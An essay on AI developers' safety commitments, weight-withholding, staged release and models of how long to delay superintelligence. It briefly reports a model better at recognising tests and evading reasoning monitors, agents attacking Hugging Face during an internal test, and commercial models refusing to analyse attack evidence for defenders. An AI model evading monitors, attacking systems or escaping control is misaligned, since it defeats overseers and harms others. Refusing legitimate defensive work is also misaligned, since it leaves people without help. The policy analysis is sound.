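Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

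OpenAI reasons that safeguards prevent less harm when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. Suppose its safeguards would stop 90% of attempts at misuse and a rival's would stop 50%. If everyone OpenAI turned away went to the rival and kept trying until they succeeded, the stricter safeguards would prevent little harm. But if many gave up instead, weakening OpenAI's safeguards to stop only 60% of attempts would cause extra harm, even though OpenAI would still be more careful than its rival. OpenAI decides which case applies, and it has a commercial interest in the answer.

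Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's capabilities, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic then replaced that pledge with a narrower one, under which it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and those who had stopped could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that stopping unilaterally would not help anyone. The players in Tan's race model reason similarly, assuming that a rival will go ahead anyway.

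Chris Painter of METR told the magazine the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that danger could grow gradually, without any single moment that caused alarm. A fixed promise to pause at a stated level of risk would have provided such a moment.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, agrees that a temporary pause by one company is not enough. He concludes that governments should stop the most dangerous development, whereas Anthropic concluded that it should not commit to stopping alone. The two positions are compatible, since a company could keep working while asking for a law that binds everyone. But its promise would not reduce the danger until the law passed.

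Anthropic's condition is also easier to meet than OpenAI's. OpenAI can lower its safeguards only after a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic can decline to delay because a rival is close behind. Amodei himself estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic's policy might never require a delay.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi reads the prospectus as meaning that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. Yet the company has postponed pretraining without an industry-wide agreement to slow down. Anthropic can still choose to wait, but competitors and the public can no longer rely on a promise that it will.

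### Who is delayed when a company withholds weights

A company that keeps a model's weights private may hope that defenders will use the extra time to fix their software. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this choice and points out that the delay affects some people more than others. A state agency may be able to steal the weights, copy the model by distillation or switch to a foreign model, while a small hospital often has none of these options.

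One policy in the model gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later. The defenders gain a head start only if they have protection in place before adversaries find an adequate substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders finish at an average rate μ, adversaries find a substitute at rate λ, and publication comes after a delay τ. The chance of a head start is

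μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

The fraction is the chance that the defenders finish before the adversaries if the weights are never published. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one side has finished by the publication date. If defenders need 12 months on average and adversaries need six, then μ is 1 a year and λ is 2. A 12-month delay then gives ⅓ × (1 − e^(−3)), or about 32%.

| Average time for defenders | Average time for adversaries | Delay before publication | Chance of a head start |
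|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 12 months | 32% |
| 12 months | 6 months | 24 months | 33% |
| 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 49% |
| 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 52% |

Doubling the delay hardly helps in the first case, because adversaries will probably have a substitute within a year anyway. Helping defenders work twice as fast raises the chance from 32% to 49%. Commey therefore recommends tying publication to milestones, such as tested repairs, not just a date.

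These times are illustrative. Commey reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading open models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap is between release dates, and an adversary may need more or less time to obtain and use a substitute. The formula also assumes that the two sides finish independently and that none of the selected defenders leaks the model.

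Withholding can even delay defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. Suppose adversaries would take six months on average to find a substitute, and defenders without early access would take 12. After a year without publication, 14% of the adversaries and 37% of these defenders would still lack one. Publishing at the start would therefore give the defenders more than twice as much extra access.

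Hugging Face ran into a version of this problem after the July attack, when its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse what the attackers had done. The models refused because the evidence contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model that they ran themselves. Commey notes that this doesn't show how often such refusals happen, or that publishing weights would have prevented the attack.

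The case for withholding is still strong. Casual attackers usually can't steal weights or build a substitute, so publication gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Built-in safeguards may stop some of them, even if experts can remove those safeguards. Since nobody can recall the weights, publishing too early may cause harm that continues for years.

Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for defenders in 31%, permanent control in 18% and publishing with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages depend on the range of assumptions and are not the chances that each policy is right. Permanent control, for example, was best in only 8% of cases with a narrower range and 32% with a wider one. The model is more useful for working out what a company should measure than for choosing its policy.

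### What a staged release can reveal

A staged release gives a model to a few users first, so that problems appear while the company can still stop the full release. It works well for faults that are fairly common in ordinary use. If a model deletes the wrong files in one session out of 1,000, a trial of 10,000 sessions will almost certainly reveal the fault. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 sessions, the same trial has less than a 10% chance of revealing it, and millions of people may be using the faulty model within days of a full release.

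A company that first releases a model only to trusted organisations will learn how well it helps them repair software, but not much about how criminals would use it. Gradually opening access to the public would teach the company more about misuse, but some misuse would occur in the process.

Real use can reveal problems that tests miss, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Staged release helps only if the company notices problems, so a model that evades monitoring could pass through every stage without anyone seeing one.

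The company also has to be willing to stop, which is easier if it has decided beforehand what would make it stop. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic tells investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that they are right. A decision to release a model becomes harder to reverse as more customers depend on it.

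When a staged release ends with publishing the model's weights, the company can stop only before that final stage. OpenAI released GPT-2, an early text-writing model, in stages in 2019. It published a small version first, looked for signs of misuse, and published the largest version 264 days after the announcement. But OpenAI could not control when others would make the same capability public, and two recent graduates published their own copy of the largest model in August, more than two months before OpenAI did.

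AI models can also cause harm before any outside user has access. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test for which the company had deliberately reduced their safeguards. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing company Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with the wrong goals would already cause harm during training or internal tests. He and some other evaluators want outside testing to begin during training, because testing just before launch would come too late to prevent an accident like the one at Hugging Face.

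## How long to delay advanced AI

The delays that AI companies announced in 2026 lasted weeks or months. Some researchers ask how many years everyone should wait before building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Waiting could give safety researchers time to prevent a disaster. But if superintelligence could cure deadly diseases, waiting would also let more people die of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate the delay that would be best for people alive today.

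### Now or never

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, because about 170,000 people die every day. He rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette.

He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at that death rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. With a probability x of the bad outcome, launching raises life expectancy if

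(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below 97%. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, it would be 33%.

The calculation also compares launching now with never launching, and leaves out launching later. The satellite team could expect 50 from launching on Friday and nothing from never launching, but 90 from testing first. Similarly, launching advanced AI at a 90% risk would give people 140 years on average, compared with 40 if it were never launched. But if ten years of research would cut the risk to 30%, waiting would give them about 770 years on average, even allowing for those who die in the meantime.

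### How long waiting pays

Bostrom's next model lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people don't live to see it. If people die at a rate m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one, and the risk falls at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here m₀ is 1/40 and m₁ is 1/1,400. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the launch should go ahead once the risk is down to about 19%. His formulas give these delays:

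| Risk if launched now | Yearly fall in risk | Best delay | Best delay with 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | None | None |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 1% | None | 29 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 1% | 14 years | 76 years |
| 80% | 10% | 14 years | 16 years |

A short delay is enough if research reduces the risk quickly, but if research is very slow, waiting may reduce the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime.

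The last column assumes that people value a year of life 3% less for each year they have to wait for it. Centuries of extra life then count for much less, so there is less reason to gamble the next few decades on them. Bostrom concludes that the best delay is usually modest, but the table shows that this depends on reasonably productive research. With a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best delay from zero to 29 years.

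A better life after the launch is a reason to launch sooner. If each year after the launch were twice as good as a year now, the 11-year delay would shrink to just under seven. Even if those years were infinitely better, the delay would not fall below about three and a half years, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy them. Dislike of risk lengthens the delay, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately.

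The model also overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. A constant death rate has to be 2.5% a year for people to have 40 years left on average. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population a year, because many people alive today are young. With 0.8% in the formula and no discounting, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies waiting about 11 years instead of eight months. The correct wait is somewhat shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages, but it is still much longer than eight months.

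### A short pause before deployment

Safety research will probably speed up once the advanced AI system exists, because researchers can then test it in confinement and use it to help with their work. Before that, they can study only weaker systems. Bostrom therefore expects a burst of very rapid progress lasting weeks or months, then perhaps a year of fairly fast progress before it slows.

Suppose a system has a 10% chance of causing disaster when it is first ready. The risk falls at a rate of 90% a year for six months, then at 10% a year. Waiting six months cuts the risk to about 3%, after which progress is too slow to justify waiting longer. If the risk fell at only 10% a year from the start, the formula would favour launching at once.

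Bostrom advises developing the system quickly and then pausing before deploying it, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In many of his scenarios it is even best to speed up development, so that the burst of safety progress made possible by having the system comes sooner.

He also considers tests that reveal how dangerous the system is. When such tests are available, nobody should fix the launch date in advance. The developer should launch early if the system keeps passing and continue working on it if it keeps failing. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

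### The people the calculation leaves out

Bostrom counts only people already alive, but he cites Damon Binder's simpler 2021 model of the survival of humanity as a whole. Under Binder's rule, humanity should wait as long as the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly risk of extinction from other causes, and launch when the two are equal.

If research cuts the launch risk by 10% a year and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, Binder's rule is to launch when the risk falls to about 0.9%. Starting from 50%, that takes 38 years, compared with nine in Bostrom's model without discounting. Replacing the 0.1% with Bostrom's 2.5% death rate for individuals raises Binder's threshold to 19%, almost exactly the same as Bostrom's. The models therefore differ mainly in whether they measure the danger of waiting by individual deaths or by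 the end of humanity.

Under the same rule, a government that fears its own destruction could launch too early. If it saw a 1% chance of being destroyed each year, it would accept a launch risk of about 9%. If a new safety technique then cut the risk from 15% to 5%, the government might launch even though humanity as a whole would do better to wait.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, objects strongly to Bostrom's leaving out future generations. He finds the omission especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to them. Bostrom leaves the analysis that includes them for later, and he has told critics that he would not endorse the narrower view all things considered. Haggstrom thinks this isn't good enough, because superintelligence may arrive before that analysis is done.

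He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, since they care about more than their own years. Bostrom's reply covers only concern for relatives who are alive now. He expects this concern to roughly cancel out, because an old person may want a later launch for a grandchild's sake, while a young person may want an earlier one for a grandparent's.

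People differ widely from the average in how much launch risk they should accept. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with a 10% chance of dying in the next year should accept a launch risk of about 50%. A healthy 20-year-old, whose chance of dying is below 0.1%, should want researchers to remove nearly all the risk first. Bostrom accepts that these interests conflict. He argues that a society which gives extra weight to the worst off should launch earlier, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose.

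But giving old people's interests extra weight is not the same as asking young people whether they agree to the risk. Haggstrom wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first, and criticises the paper for never mentioning consent. OpenAI writes in *a blueprint for a federal framework* that democratic processes, rather than any single lab, should decide the pace of AI. That condition is easier to meet, since one country's voters could satisfy it while exposing everyone else to the danger.

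Finally, Haggstrom worries that politicians and company heads, Amodei in particular, will use the argument to justify haste. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. Amodei has since called publicly for slower progress, so the worry has not come true in his case, at least in his public statements.

### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter about "pacing the frontier", which means controlling how soon AI reaches new levels of ability. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. About a week later, the group behind *AI 2027* offered four options for American regulation in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*:

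- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with all computing power going to customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research;
- a rule that companies may use only models at least nine months old for AI research;
- a cap on each company's risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors.

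The AI Futures Project thinks the risk cap would work best if regulators implemented it well, but it expects companies to press the assessors for lenient estimates. It admits that 1% a month is an enormous risk. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

A government that limits risk may also want to limit delay, so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks when a government can promise both. Gan takes most of the numbers from an AI Futures Project example, which covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A rival would need about a year to catch up if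 the leader stopped, so Gan lets no stage of development arrive more than 12 months late. Gan caps the risk at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies.

Whether a government can keep both promises depends on how much a month of research improves safety. For a starting value, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's guess that a risk cap could lower the 75% to about 40%, and assumes that a one-year pause at the start would produce that reduction. This implies that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3% of all later risk.

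The final model would be about 57 times too dangerous without any safety research, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. With all of a company's computing power, each halving would take almost three months, and the whole job at least 17.2 months. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. Research can therefore be less productive than Gan's starting value, but if its productivity falls below 17.2/30, or 0.57, of that value, the company cannot keep both promises under any policy.

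Even 0.57 may not be enough, because the company also needs computing power to develop its models. Gan proposes a policy that works at 0.69 or above, and doesn't know whether any policy works between 0.57 and 0.69. For the first 12 months, the company stops development and uses all its computing power for safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late. Computing power doubles every six months, so by then development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety.

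Under this policy, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 8% at a productivity of 0.69 and 2% at the starting value. But customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value they would otherwise have received over five years. If the government could rule out a productivity below the starting value, seven and a half months of learning would be enough. Customers would then lose only 4.1%, though the risk would again be 8%.

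A ceiling on monthly risk does not guarantee results this good. If all three companies stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months, the chance that one of them would cause a catastrophe would be 77%. The overall risk is low under Gan's policy because the monthly risk stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

A risk cap also makes the length of the delay hard to predict. Gan's version of the cap would delay development by 25 months if safety research were half as productive as initially assumed, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. Setting minimum shares of computing power for safety research makes the dates predictable but leaves the risk uncertain. If the research achieved nothing, these minimums would raise the chance of catastrophe by about five percentage points, because slower development means more time living with each dangerous model.

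All these results rest on judgments rather than measurements. The 75% risk estimate is one group's opinion, and Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates were 5% to 10%. He finds that a lower risk would leave the minimum at 0.57, but only because he lowers the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed the same and the full-speed risk were 25%, the minimum would fall to about 0.35.

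Nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in these terms either. According to Gan, Amodei thinks that slower progress could give researchers an extra year or two, and that better models already let them achieve much more than they once could. If Amodei is right, both promises become easier to keep, but regulators still have no number to rely on.

### Early months and late months

In Gan's scenario, the first months of a pause do the most good. Early models are fairly safe while researchers work, and what the researchers learn protects every later stage. Three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. By month 15.9 of 18, pausing another month does more harm than good, because the existing model is already dangerous and there is little development left to protect.

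The AI Futures Project, by contrast, cares most about slowing down late, when the risks are higher and smarter AI can help with safety research. Gan tests this by supposing that research becomes three times as productive by the end and that half of what researchers learn early goes out of date. A one-year pause then works best if it starts at month 9.2, which lowers the risk from 75% to 27%, compared with 30% if it starts at once. Under only one of these assumptions, starting at once is best or very nearly so. In these examples, pausing at all matters much more than choosing the best month.

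Bostrom's case for a late pause also depends on his assumption that AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so a finished system is safe to study for a few months. He accounts for other dangers growing during that time, but not for the system itself escaping. In Gan's model, however, a powerful system is dangerous every month it exists.

Which advice is better therefore depends on whether developers can contain a finished system. The attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, is a reason to doubt that they can, although it was far less serious than a permanent loss of control.

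### A much longer halt, or none

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a much longer delay. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they call for a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom says their proposed treaty has no time limit, though he thinks they would like someone to build superintelligence eventually.

Someone who considers disaster almost certain and expects little from safety research could accept Bostrom's whole method, including his focus on people alive today, and still favour a very long halt. If the risk is 99% and research lowers it by only 1% a year, his formula gives a delay of 36 years, or 97 with 3% discounting. If research never lowered the risk, the right choice would be never to launch.

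Bostrom warns that a long halt could push development into secret or military projects, require oppressive enforcement or turn into a permanent ban. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the halt, so AI could advance suddenly when it ended. A pause that came too early might also seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again.

He thinks it is less risky for the leading company to use up its lead on safety work, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But leads are short, so such a pause might last only a few months. A government or an international agreement could make it longer, but that would also bring more of the dangers he lists.

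Others, such as the investor Marc Andreessen, reject any slowdown. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI down will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented, and called such deaths a form of murder. Bostrom agrees that delay would lead to deaths, but his model also includes the deaths a launch might cause. In that model, if research could halve the risk each year, launching immediately would be best only when the risk was already below about 3%.

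Winter and Bullock (2026) argue in *Radical Optionality* that safety and speed may conflict less than people assume, because some policies would reduce risk without meaningfully slowing innovation. They think governments should avoid overregulating now but build the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. This would give governments more options later while sacrificing little now. But it works only if governments notice the danger and act on it before a company does something irreversible.
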